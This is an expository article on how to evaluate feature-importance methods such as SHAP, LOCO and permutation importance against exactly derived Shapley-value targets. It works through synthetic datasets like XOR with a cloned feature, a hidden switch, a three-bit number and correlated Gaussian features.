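# Testing feature-importance methods on exact synthetic datasets

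## What an importance score measures and why it is hard to check

In statistics and machine learning, feature importance scores express how much each input variable matters to an outcome or to a prediction of it. The input variables are called features. In a table of loan applications, they might be the applicant's income, age and existing debt. A model is a function, usually fitted to past cases, that turns the features of a new case into a prediction, such as the probability that the borrower will default. An importance method assigns each feature a score. A global score summarizes a feature's importance over all cases, while a local score concerns a single prediction, such as how much one applicant's debt raised the predicted probability of default.

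Analysts drop features with low importance scores to make a model smaller and faster, medical researchers treat high scores as hints about where to look next, and auditors use the scores to check whether a lending model relies on something the law forbids. All of these uses require the scores to be right, but it is not obvious what makes a score right. A bank can check a prediction of default by waiting to see whether the borrower pays, but no later event will show how important income was.

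A proper check of importance scores needs an importance target, which is an exactly defined quantity that the scores should equal, and the target's value for the dataset. That value is the ground-truth importance if it comes from a derivation or from how the data was built, rather than from another estimate.

### Common methods

Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO, where "covariate" means feature) both give global scores. For permutation importance, the analyst takes a trained model, shuffles one feature's column so that each row gets another row's value, and records how much the model's accuracy falls. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests (*Variable importance without impossible data*, 2022). The method takes little compute because the model isn't retrained, but shuffling can produce impossible rows, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of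 work experience. LOCO avoids such rows because the analyst instead trains a second model without the feature and compares the two models' errors.

LIME and SHAP are the best-known local methods. LIME generates variations of one case, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear formula to those predictions. The formula's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, takes the gap between the model's prediction for a case and its average prediction, and divides it among the features using a formula from game theory. Analysts often average SHAP values over many cases to get a global score. A related method, SAGE, applies the same formula to the model's error over a whole dataset.

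Gradient methods score a feature by the partial derivative of the model's output with respect to that feature at a given case or, in the variant called integrated gradients, by a sum of such derivatives along a path from a reference input to the case. A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a feature that affects the output nowhere has no effect near a given case, and that a feature with no effect near the case has a derivative of zero there, but neither converse is true. For example, the function f(x) = x² has a derivative of zero at x = 0, although x alone determines the output.

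### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide what a team has earned among its members. For features, a value function v(S) takes the place of the earnings: it is a number for how much information the set of features S gives about the outcome, with v = 0 for the empty set. With p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

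The term in square brackets is what j adds to a set S of features that are already known. If the features are revealed one at a time, the fraction in front is the share of all p! possible orders in which exactly the features of S come before j. The features of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before j, and the remaining ones in (p − |S| − 1)! ways after it. Multiplying the two gives the number of such orders, and dividing by p! gives their share. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what j adds over all orders. Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues (2023) explain it the same way in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*.

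Suppose the loan table has only two features, income and debt, which can be added in two orders. Let v be the share of the variation in outcomes that the best possible prediction accounts for. In this invented example, v is 0.30 for income alone, 0.20 for debt alone and 0.60 for the pair. Income adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Debt adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.60, the share the pair accounts for. If the features overlapped so that the pair accounted for only 0.40, income would add 0.30 or 0.20, and debt would add 0.20 or 0.10. Their Shapley values would fall to 0.25 and 0.15, even though each feature would be as informative by itself as before.

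The formula does not specify v, so two scores can both be Shapley values and have little in common beyond the averaging. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected prediction given the values of the features in S for the case being explained. Pries and colleagues instead measure how far knowing the features in S shifts the distribution of the outcome, which involves no model. Software adds further approximations. Kernel SHAP, a widely used fast version, treats the features as independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that this may give very wrong explanations when the features are dependent, even for a linear model.

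### Four targets under one name

In the simulation study *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026), Yasenov and Adams-Cohen derive three numerical targets from a single value function and add a yes-or-no target. Let R(S) be the smallest average error that any predictor can reach using only the features in S, and let R(∅) be the error of the best constant guess. The value function is v(S) = R(∅) − R(S), the reduction in error that S makes possible. With squared error, v(S) equals the variance of the best prediction from S.

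Structural importance is 1 if the best prediction from all features depends on feature j, so that no function of the other features could reproduce it, and 0 otherwise. Marginal importance is v({j}), the value of the feature on its own. Conditional importance, which LOCO estimates, is v(all features) − v(all features except j), the value lost by removing only feature j. Shapley importance is the formula above with this v. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) expresses several common scores in much the same way, as different calculations on one value function.

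A small example in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen shows how far the four can diverge. Z and W are independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Y = ZW + noise. A third feature, Q, is not used to generate Y but has correlation ρ with Z, which makes it a proxy for Z.

Z alone gives v = 0, because W is positive as often as negative and the best guess at ZW is therefore 0 whatever Z is. The same holds for W alone, Q alone, and Z with Q. Z and W together give v = 1, the variance of their product. Given W and Q, the best guess at Z is ρQ, so the best guess at Y is ρQW and v is its variance, ρ². All three features together give v = 1, because Q adds nothing once Z and W are known.

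Marginal importance is thus 0 for every feature. For conditional importance, remove one feature at a time from the full set. Without Z, v drops from 1 to ρ², so Z gets 1 − ρ². Without W it drops to 0, so W gets 1. Without Q nothing changes, so Q gets 0. The Shapley value needs all six orders:

| Order of revealing | Z adds | W adds | Q adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, W, Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z, Q, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
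| W, Z, Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W, Q, Z | 1 − ρ² | 0 | ρ² |
| Q, Z, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q, W, Z | 1 − ρ² | ρ² | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 − ρ²/3 | 1/2 + ρ²/6 | ρ²/6 |

With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the four targets come out as follows:

| Target | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

Depending on which column's definition is used, Q has either no importance or more than half as much as Z, and Z is either indispensable or nearly dispensable. As ρ approaches 1, Q becomes an identical copy of Z. The conditional importance of Z then shrinks to 0, while the Shapley values approach 1/6 for Z, 1/6 for Q and 2/3 for W. None of these results comes from an arithmetic mistake. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen stress that shared Shapley credit for a proxy is not an error, and that the three numerical targets coincide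 only in very special cases, such as a purely additive outcome with independent features.

What an importance score measures also depends on the choice of error measure. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives the example of an outcome that is normally distributed with mean X₁ and variance X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent features. Under squared error, the best prediction is X₁, so X₂ has no importance under any of the four definitions. Yet X₂ determines how uncertain the prediction is, which would matter to an insurer, for example. A value function that measured shifts in the whole distribution of the outcome would assign X₂ some importance.

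### Two scores for one feature

Pries and colleagues motivate their work with a case in which SHAP gave a feature a score of 3.19 and another method gave the same feature 0.265. They ask which score is correct and whether it means the feature is important. Both scores come from *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020), which used a sample of 10,000 rows with two binary features. The outcome is 1 when exactly one of the features is 1 (the XOR rule), so neither feature is informative alone. The second method used the Shapley formula with distance correlation as the value function. Distance correlation is a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent.

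Much of this gap comes from the units. SHAP values are on the same scale as the model's output, and 3.19 is too large to be a difference between two probabilities, so the output was presumably in log-odds. The distance-correlation scores add up to 0.53, which is the distance correlation between the outcome and the pair of features. Dividing each set of scores by its total gives each feature exactly one half under both methods.

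Rescaling does not help with the other results that Fryer and colleagues report for the same data. Measures that relate the outcome to one feature at a time gave both features 0. This is the correct marginal importance, so these measures are wrong only if the intended target is different. The built-in score of XGBoost, a popular program that predicts by adding up many decision trees, gave one feature 1 and the other 0. This split matches none of the four targets, because the two features are interchangeable in the rule and any target computed from the distribution alone must give them equal importance. Fryer and colleagues could confidently call the split misleading because they had written the rule themselves.

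### Why real data give no reference values

An analyst cannot have that confidence with real loan applications, because all four targets are properties of the distribution that the data came from, and the table of past applications is only a sample of it. In principle, the analyst could estimate v(S) by training a good model on every subset of the features, but thirty features have more than a billion subsets. The estimates would also include the models' errors, so the check would only compare one estimate with another.

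*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that people usually fit one model and treat its importances as the truth. It explains that this is unsafe because several models can predict a dataset about equally well and still give different importances, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A separate issue is whether a fact about the model can be taken as a fact about the data. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for feature-importance analysis, therefore distinguishes between studying the fitted model, the learning procedure and the data-generating process.

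Because they lack reference values, many researchers test explanations for fidelity, meaning how well they reproduce the model's output. They might check whether LIME's linear formula matches the model's predictions, or whether blanking out the highest-scoring features changes the output most. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, in 41 families, and treated fidelity as the foundation of such evaluation. Several studies have since tested the metrics themselves and found many of the common ones unreliable and unstable from one experiment to the next. The paper compares evaluating explanations without reference values to evaluating a clustering of data that has no true labels.

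Two explanations can both have perfect fidelity and still assign different importance to the same feature. Suppose a model predicts weight from a table that lists people's height twice, in centimetres and in inches (a pair of features that Harel and colleagues mention in another connection). One explanation credits the centimetres with the whole effect of height, and another credits each column with half. Both reproduce the predicted weight of every person in the data, so both have perfect fidelity. Agreement with the model's output constrains the total of the scores much more tightly than it constrains how that total is divided among the features, which is what an importance score is meant to show.

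When a method blanks out a feature, the model still needs a value in its place. The replacement can create an input unlike any the model has seen before, and the change in output then reflects how unusual the input is as well as how important the feature is. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also note that a score may correctly measure how much a fitted model relies on a feature and still be a wrong measure of the feature's predictive value in the population.

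### The dispute over the correct target

Researchers who create a synthetic dataset know its distribution, which removes one difficulty. They must still choose which target to derive from it, and papers disagree on that choice.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, argue that importance has no ground truth, because methods typically differ in how they define importance, not in how well they estimate an agreed quantity. Their example is redlining, in which a lending model that never receives the applicant's race may still discriminate by using the neighbourhood as a stand-in. An auditor who wants to detect this needs a method that can give importance to race, even though the model does not use it. Some researchers in sensitivity analysis, the study of how the inputs of a computer model drive its output, want a method that never gives importance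 to an unused feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues make a similar point with house prices. The number of rooms and the floor area carry largely the same information, and whether both should score lower for that reason depends on whether one wants to measure unique contributions or usefulness for prediction. *Top-$k$ Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) assumes that each method may define its own ground truth.

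On this view, the right target depends on the purpose, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match each target to a use. Structural importance suits deciding whether a variable belongs in the predictive signal at all. Marginal importance suits screening, or assessing a cheap measurement that will be used alone. Conditional importance suits decisions about acquiring more data. For someone who already has W and Q and is deciding whether to pay for Z, the relevant value is the 0.19. Shapley importance suits dividing credit among correlated measurements of the same underlying thing.

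The opposing case starts from axioms. Shapley proved that only his value meets four conditions: the values sum to v of the full set, features that add the same to every set get the same value, a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero, and the values for the sum of two value functions equal the sums of the values for each function. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) finds these conditions very compelling and recommends the value for features that depend on one another. Pries and colleagues add other requirements, including a known range, since nobody can interpret a score of 4.2 without knowing the highest possible score. Some fixed requirements are useful in practice because, if all definitions are equally good, a developer can excuse any strange score as the answer to a different question, and no method can fail a test. Even so, Pries and colleagues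 concede that what someone wants from an importance method is "certainly subjective".

Other axioms seem equally reasonable but lead to different scores. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a "minimal axiom": a feature gets zero exactly when it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. The Shapley value violates it. Take two features with correlation 0.6 and an outcome that equals the first one. The second feature explains 0.36 of the variance when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.18 rather than the zero the axiom requires. Reyero Lobo and colleagues see this as a risk of false discovery. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020), by contrast, requires that a feature score at least what it adds when all others are present, that removing other features never raise the score, and that the score be as small as these two requirements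 allow. The only function that satisfies all three is the largest amount the feature adds to any set. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) shares part of this motivation, holding that a feature should keep its importance when it is duplicated, whereas the Shapley value splits credit between the copies.

These positions give three different scores for the proxy Q at ρ = 0.9. The minimal axiom requires a score of 0, and the Shapley value is 0.135. The largest-contribution rule gives 0.81, because Q adds that much to W when Z is missing. The same rule gives Z and W the full score of 1 each.

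Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question the Shapley axioms. They argue that most subsets of the features make poor models, so it is unclear why a score should depend on every subset, and that there is no reason to expect importances to add up when features interact. They also question what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, whereas a LOCO score is the rise in error after dropping a feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example where additivity is a problem. If a model multiplies d independent features, each centred on zero, every feature gets the same local Shapley value, the product divided by d. With inputs of 0.1, 1 and 10, the product is 1, so each feature gets one third despite their different sizes.

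The rival axioms in Verdinelli and Wasserman require a score to ignore correlation between features and to equal the squared coefficient in a linear model. They found that correcting scores to do this introduces new biases into the estimates. They ultimately recommend a slightly modified LOCO, which does not satisfy their correlation axiom in general.

Some attractive axioms conflict, so no method can satisfy them all. Harel and colleagues prove that the axioms behind the largest-contribution rule are incompatible with requiring global values and global importances to be the averages of the local ones. That requirement seems reasonable, since it would be odd for age to matter overall but not for any single borrower. The conflict arises because the rule takes a maximum, and the average of many maxima is not generally equal to the maximum of the averages.

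The purpose view seems the better supported of the two, because the axioms vary with what the score is meant to do. A method can still be wrong under this view. A null feature, one that adds no information alone or together with any other features, gets zero on all four of the targets above and on the largest-contribution rule. Two features that add the same to every set get equal scores on all of them. The XGBoost split of 1 and 0 fails that second requirement whichever axioms one prefers. The targets disagree on the scores for proxies and clones, so a tester who includes them has to name the target before counting an answer as wrong.

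Raskutti and colleagues conclude from this that experiments should benchmark methods against one another only if they measure the same notion of relevance. This rule still allows comparing LOCO with conditional permutation importance, which replaces a feature's values with draws that fit the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that under squared error, both methods estimate the conditional importance defined above, up to a factor of two. Some textbook accounts treat the two as incomparable because only LOCO retrains the model. When the data's distribution is known, an analyst can compute the conditional importance and see which method comes closer.

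## Datasets whose importances can be derived exactly

A researcher can derive importances on paper by writing down the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, computing v(S) for every set of features, and putting the results into the Shapley formula. Two features form only three non-empty sets and four form fifteen, so the calculation for a small dataset fits on a page. Pries and colleagues published the importances of 28 such datasets in January 2023. They wrote out proofs for two of the rules behind these values, and the other values follow from the same kind of arithmetic.

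### The Berkelmans-Pries dependency

Their value function is a measure of dependence that the same four researchers had introduced a year earlier. Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022), in *The BP Dependency Function*, start from the idea that Y depends on X to the extent that learning X changes the probabilities of Y. Suppose half of all borrowers default. Half have high debt, and 80% of those default, against 20% of the rest. Learning that a borrower has high debt raises the probability of default from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the probability of repayment from 0.5 to 0.2, a total shift of 0.6. Learning that the debt is low gives a shift of the same size in the other direction, so the average shift is 0.6. In general, the average shift is

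$$\mathrm{UD}(X,Y)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_y\bigl|p(y\mid x)-p(y)\bigr|$$

The largest possible shift comes from a feature that reveals Y itself. Learning that Y = y raises the probability of y from p(y) to 1 and lowers all the others to 0, which makes a shift of 2(1 − p(y)). The average over all y is UD(Y,Y) = 2(1 − Σp(y)²). Berkelmans and colleagues prove that no discrete feature can shift a discrete outcome further, and they divide by this maximum:

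$$\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X)=\frac{\mathrm{UD}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{UD}(Y,Y)}$$

For the borrowers, the maximum is 2(1 − ¼ − ¼) = 1, so the dependency of default on debt is 0.6. The dependency is 0 exactly when X and Y are independent, and 1 when X determines Y. The dependency of Y on X can differ from that of X on Y. If X is a random whole number from 1 to 4 and Y records whether X is odd or even, the dependency of Y on X is 1, but the dependency of X on Y is only 2/3, because knowing Y still leaves two possible values for X.

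When the outcome is yes or no with even odds, the number also equals 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best guess of the outcome from X. Guessing "default" for high debt and "repayment" for low debt is right 80% of the time, so the number is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

For a set of features S, v(S) = Dep(Y | S) is the dependency of Y on the combination of their values, treated as a single variable. Adding a feature never lowers this dependency, so no importance is negative. The importances add up to the dependency of Y on all the features together.

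### XOR, with and without a clone

In the XOR dataset, X₁ and X₂ are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Y is their XOR. Neither feature alone is informative about Y, but together they determine it, so v is 0 for each feature alone and 1 for the pair. The feature that comes second in an order therefore adds 1, and the first adds 0. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each has an importance of 1/2.

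With a clone of X₁ added, a set has v = 1 if it contains X₂ and at least one of the two copies, and v = 0 otherwise. X₂ adds 1 unless it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, so its importance is 2/3. When X₂ does come first, the copy that follows it adds 1, so the two copies split the remaining 1/3 equally and get 1/6 each. The importances in the product example Y = ZW above approached the same three values as the proxy approached an exact copy.

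The clone adds no information, but it reduces the importance of X₁ from 1/2 to 1/6 and raises that of X₂ from 1/2 to 2/3. The two copies have a total importance of 1/3, less than X₁ had alone. The importances shift because either copy can replace the other, but X₂ has no substitute.

Anyone who rebuilds these datasets should take the feature values from the main text of Pries and colleagues. The appendix gives the values as 1 and 2 but keeps the formula Y = X₁(1 − X₂) + X₂(1 − X₁), which is XOR only for 0 and 1. With 1 and 2, the formula gives three outcomes, 0, −1 and −4, and each feature alone has a dependency of 0.4. The two features in the plain dataset would still get 1/2 each, but adding the clone would give importances of about 0.23, 0.23 and 0.53 instead of the published 0.167, 0.167 and 0.667.

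### A hidden switch

XOR yields only a few simple fractions as importances, but the probability dataset of Pries and colleagues can produce any importance between 0 and 1. A hidden switch S is 1 with probability p and 2 otherwise. Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, and each is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The features are X₁ = Z₁ + (S − 1) and X₂ = Z₂ + (S − 1). The outcome is Y = ⌊X_S/2⌋, which is half the value of the feature that S selects, rounded down. Rounding removes the added S − 1, so Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability for either value of S.

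Because of the added S − 1, either feature alone reveals the switch S. If X₁ is even, then S = 1 and X₁ determines Y. If X₁ is odd, Y depends on X₂, and X₁ gives no information about Z₂. Learning X₁ therefore makes Y certain with probability p and otherwise leaves it at even odds, so v({X₁}) = p. Similarly, v({X₂}) = 1 − p, and the pair has v = 1. X₁ adds p if it comes first and 1 − (1 − p) = p if it comes second, so its importance is p, and that of X₂ is 1 − p.

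Pries and colleagues use eleven versions, with p running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The appendix also has a misprint here, adding S to the features instead of S − 1. With S, rounding would no longer remove the switch, Y would take three values, and at p = 0.1 the first feature would score about 0.13.

### A three-bit number

Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be independent fair bits and Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + 4X₃, so Y is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7. The largest possible shift is 2(1 − 8/64) = 7/4.

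Knowing one bit leaves four of the eight numbers possible. Their probabilities rise from 1/8 to 1/4 and the other four fall to 0, a total shift of 1. Dividing this by 7/4, the shift when all three bits are known, gives a dependency of 4/7. Knowing two bits leaves two numbers, which rise from 1/8 to 1/2 while the other six fall to 0, so the shift is 3/2 and the dependency is 6/7. Knowing all three bits gives a dependency of 1. The first bit revealed therefore adds 4/7, the second 2/7 and the third 1/7. Each bit comes first, second and third equally often across the possible orders, so its average contribution is 1/3.

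With a clone of X₁ there are four features. Follow one of the two copies through the possible orders:

- In a quarter of them it comes first and adds 4/7.
- In a quarter it comes second. It adds 2/7 if X₂ or X₃ came before it, which has probability 2/3, and nothing if the other copy did.
- In a quarter it comes third. It adds 1/7 if X₂ and X₃ both came before it, which has probability 1/3, and otherwise nothing.
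- In the last quarter it comes last, after the other copy, and adds nothing.

$$\frac14\left(\frac47+\frac23\cdot\frac27+\frac13\cdot\frac17\right)=\frac{17}{84}\approx 0.202$$

The four importances add up to 1, so X₂ and X₃ each have half of the remaining 50/84, or 25/84 ≈ 0.298. Both numbers match the published ones.

The clone has the opposite effect here from the one it had under XOR. The two copies of X₁ together receive 0.405, more than the 1/3 that X₁ received alone, and the importances of X₂ and X₃ fall although those features are unchanged. This happens because the first bit revealed gets 4/7 of the credit, the second 2/7 and the third 1/7, and a bit with two copies is more likely to be revealed first.

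A feature can also determine the outcome completely and still score well below 1. Pries and colleagues add Y² to these four features as a fifth. Y² alone determines Y, so it provides whatever information is still missing when it is added. Its importance is only 71/210, or 0.338, because the other features have often provided most of the information by then. The、copies fall to 0.148 each, and X₂ and X₃ to 0.183 each.

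### Correlated continuous features

All the datasets so far are deliberately discrete. Berkelmans and colleagues also define their dependency for continuous variables, with integrals in place of sums, but computing it from data requires sorting the values into bins, and the result depends on the bins. In one experiment, they drew 5,000 values of a uniform X and added a little normal noise to get Y. The true dependency was about 0.621. The estimate was too high with few bins, fell as they used more, and then rose again, and even its lowest point was slightly above the true value.

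The number of bins also affects importances. In another of the published datasets, three features record the same outcome, which has 1,000 equally likely values, using 10, 50 and 1,000 bins. Their importances are 0.297, 0.342 and 0.361.

For continuous features, it is easier to use the value function Var(E[Y | X_S]), which Yasenov and Adams-Cohen obtain under squared error. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) calculates it for a weighted sum of two correlated normal features. Let Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ.

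Given X₁, the best guess at X₂ is ρX₁, so the best guess at Y is (β₁ + ρβ₂)X₁. The variance of that guess is its squared coefficient. The same reasoning holds for X₂, and the pair explains everything:

$$v(\{1\})=(\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)^2,\quad v(\{2\})=(\beta_2+\rho\beta_1)^2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=\beta_1^2+2\rho\beta_1\beta_2+\beta_2^2$$

X₁ adds v({1}) when it comes first and v({1,2}) − v({2}) when it comes second. The average of the two is

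$$\phi_1=\beta_1^2\Bigl(1-\frac{\rho^2}{2}\Bigr)+\rho\beta_1\beta_2+\beta_2^2\,\frac{\rho^2}{2}$$

Swapping β₁ and β₂ in the formula for φ₁ gives φ₂. Adding independent noise to Y changes neither value, because it does not affect the variance of the best prediction.

With β = (2, 1) and ρ = 0.5, the three values of v are 2.5² = 6.25, 2² = 4, and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Then φ₁ = ½(6.25 + 7 − 4) = 4.625 and φ₂ = ½(4 + 7 − 6.25) = 2.375, which add up to 7. Without correlation the two features would have 4 and 1 of a total of 5, so a positive correlation has moved the smaller feature from 20% of the variance to 34%. The sign of the correlation matters as well:

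| ρ | Total variance | Marginal (X₁, X₂) | Shapley (X₁, X₂) | Conditional (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.25, 4 | 4.625, 2.375 | 3, 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 2.25, 0 | 2.625, 0.375 | 3, 0.75 |

At ρ = −0.5, the correlation between X₁ and X₂ exactly cancels the direct effect of X₂ on Y. X₂ alone is then useless for predicting Y, although its coefficient in the formula for Y is 1.

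With two features, the Shapley value always lies halfway between marginal and conditional importance. With more features, it can fall outside the range between them, as an example from Iooss and Prieur shows. In Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, all three features have variance 1, X₂ is independent of the other two, and X₁ and X₃ have a squared correlation of 0.5. The marginal and conditional importance of X₃ are then both 0.5, but its Shapley value is 0.583.

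*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* extends the derivation to a weighted sum of any number of jointly normal features. The contribution of feature j to a known set is the squared covariance between j and the still unknown part of the sum, divided by the variance of j, with both computed given the known set. A tester can therefore calculate the ground truth for, say, ten correlated features without simulation. The paper also shows that two features have equal Shapley values whenever each determines the other. Its example is the function 1,000,000·x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1,000,000·x₂. The first feature has by far the larger coefficient and variance, but the two are equally important because either one is enough to compute the result.

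### What the proofs establish

Each derivation above proves that the importances are correct, assuming that v is the right value function and that the Shapley formula is the right way to average it. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) point out that Shapley's axioms apply only to the averaging, and that no way of averaging can correct for a badly chosen v.

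There are many choices of v. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists options including explained variance and the best accuracy or R² that a class of models can reach using only S, and describes choosing v to suit the application. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes a set of known flaws in SHAP scores solely to the choice of v. It replaces the usual average prediction with a function that credits a feature when adding it to a set of fixed features makes that set sufficient for the prediction.

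How much the choice matters depends on the dataset. The next table compares the Berkelmans-Pries dependency with mutual information, which measures in bits how much S reduces the uncertainty about Y, and with explained variance. Each v is scaled to equal 1 for complete knowledge of Y.

| Dataset | Berkelmans-Pries | Mutual information | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
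| XOR, X₁ cloned | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Probability | p, 1 − p | p, 1 − p | p, 1 − p |
| Three bits | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/21, 4/21, 16/21 |
| Three bits, X₁ cloned | 17/84, 17/84, 25/84, 25/84 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/42, 1/42, 4/21, 16/21 |

The first two rows agree because every set of XOR features either determines Y, which all three measures score as 1, or gives no information about it, which they score as 0. In the probability dataset, a feature determines Y with probability p and is otherwise uninformative, and all three measures give it a value of p.

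The three measures give different importances for the three-bit number. Explained variance treats Y as a quantity, so the bit that contributes 4 to it matters sixteen times as much as the bit that contributes 1. The other two measures treat the eight numbers as labels, and they differ from each other once a bit is cloned. Under mutual information, each independent bit always adds exactly one bit, whichever features were added before it, so the copies split the share of X₁ and the other shares stay the same. The published 0.202 and 0.298 are correct to the last digit for the Berkelmans-Pries dependency, but they would be errors for a method that estimates mutual information.

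One of these measures can detect a relationship where another detects none. Berkelmans and colleagues consider a Y that is uniform between −1 and 1, with X = Y². Knowing X narrows infinitely many possible values of Y down to two, and the dependency is 1. But those two values are equally far above and below zero, so the best prediction of Y from X is always 0, and the explained variance is 0.

Berkelmans and colleagues chose eight requirements for a dependency measure, one of which concerns random selection. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and an observer sees the result of one, picked at random, without knowing which coin it was. The dependency of the first coin on the visible result must equal the probability that the first coin was picked, here 1/2. The scaled mutual information is 0.19 and the explained variance is 0.25. None of the 13 earlier measures that Berkelmans and colleagues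 examined meets this requirement in general. They prove that their own measure, the Berkelmans-Pries dependency, meets it, but not that no other measure could. The probability dataset also involves a random selection, but it doesn't favour their measure, because the observer can tell from odd and even values which feature the switch selected. With that knowledge, the Berkelmans-Pries dependency, scaled mutual information and explained variance agree.

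The dependency can also miss useful information. Pries and colleagues warn that two shifts of equal average size can differ in how much they help prediction. In a slightly changed version of their example, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits. Given X₂ alone, the probability of Y = 1 is either 1/4 or 3/4. If X₁ is 0, these probabilities move outward to 1/8 and 7/8, and if X₁ is 1, they move inward to 3/8 and 5/8. The average shift is 0.5 with or without X₁, and X₁ alone shifts nothing, so its importance is exactly 0. This follows from the link to accuracy mentioned earlier, since X₁ never changes which outcome is more likely. A lender would still want to know whether a borrower's risk is 1/8 or 3/8. Explained variance gives X₁ a small positive importance, 1/32 against 9/32 for X₂.

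Scores for single predictions also depend on v. Il Idrissi and colleagues use the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated normal features. At the point (1, 0) with ρ = 0.5, the conditional averages that SHAP was originally built on give the first feature 1.25 and the second −0.75. A newer value function, which replaces those averages with a different projection, gives 1 and 0. They consider the second pair of scores more faithful to the model's formula.

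The averaging method can also be chosen, though Il Idrissi and colleagues think this choice matters less than that of v. They think the only property worth insisting on is that the scores add up to the quantity under study. They describe an alternative called proportional marginal effects. For Y = X₁ + X₂ and a third, unused feature with correlation ρ to X₁, the Shapley shares are ½(1 − ρ²/2), ½ and ρ²/4, while the proportional marginal effects are ½, ½ and 0. At least in this example, the alternative avoids the problem raised by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, that irrelevant features receive credit, while keeping the total fixed.

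### How far symmetry settles the matter

Pries and colleagues call the importances of their datasets natural and defensible, but concede that it "remains subjective" which values are correct. For XOR, however, they have an argument that doesn't use their dependency function. The two features play the same role, so they should get the same score, and together they determine the outcome, so the scores should add up to 1. Each feature should therefore score 1/2.

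XGBoost's split of 1 and 0 failed the first condition, which is hard to reject. The second is a reasonable convention. Fryer and colleagues, whose distance-correlation scores respect the symmetry, note that distance correlation reaches 1 only for linear relationships. Their scores therefore add up to less than 1, even though the features determine the outcome. A linear R² would do worse, giving both features 0.

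The argument is weaker for the other datasets. When the XOR dataset includes a clone, symmetry requires only that the two copies get the same score, so 0, 0 and 1 would satisfy both conditions as well as 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 do. For the probability dataset, symmetry is enough at p = 1/2, and the scores at p = 0 and p = 1 follow because one feature is then irrelevant. At p = 0.3, we also have to assume that a feature that determines the outcome 30% of the time has an importance of 0.3, which is easy to accept but is still a choice of v.

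For the three-bit number, even the symmetry between features depends on v. Exchanging the lowest and highest bits turns the outcome 1 into 4 and 3 into 6. If the outcomes are treated as labels for eight categories, the three features are interchangeable and should each get an importance of 1/3, but this does not hold if the outcomes are treated as amounts of money.

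## Fixed draws and the sampling noise they remove

The derivations above concern probability distributions, but an importance method receives a table of rows. If a tester fills the table by random sampling, its proportions differ a little from the probabilities, so a method can measure the table perfectly and still give importances that differ from the derived ones. Pries and colleagues avoid this by fixing in advance how many rows each combination of values gets, which they call a fixed draw. In the resulting exact dataset, each combination's share of the rows equals its probability.

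### Building an exact dataset

The construction takes four steps:

1. List every combination of values that can occur, including the values of hidden variables, and work out its probability.
2. Choose a number of rows n and multiply each probability by n.
3. If all the products are whole numbers, write each combination into the table that many times. Otherwise, choose another n.
4. Delete the columns of the hidden variables.

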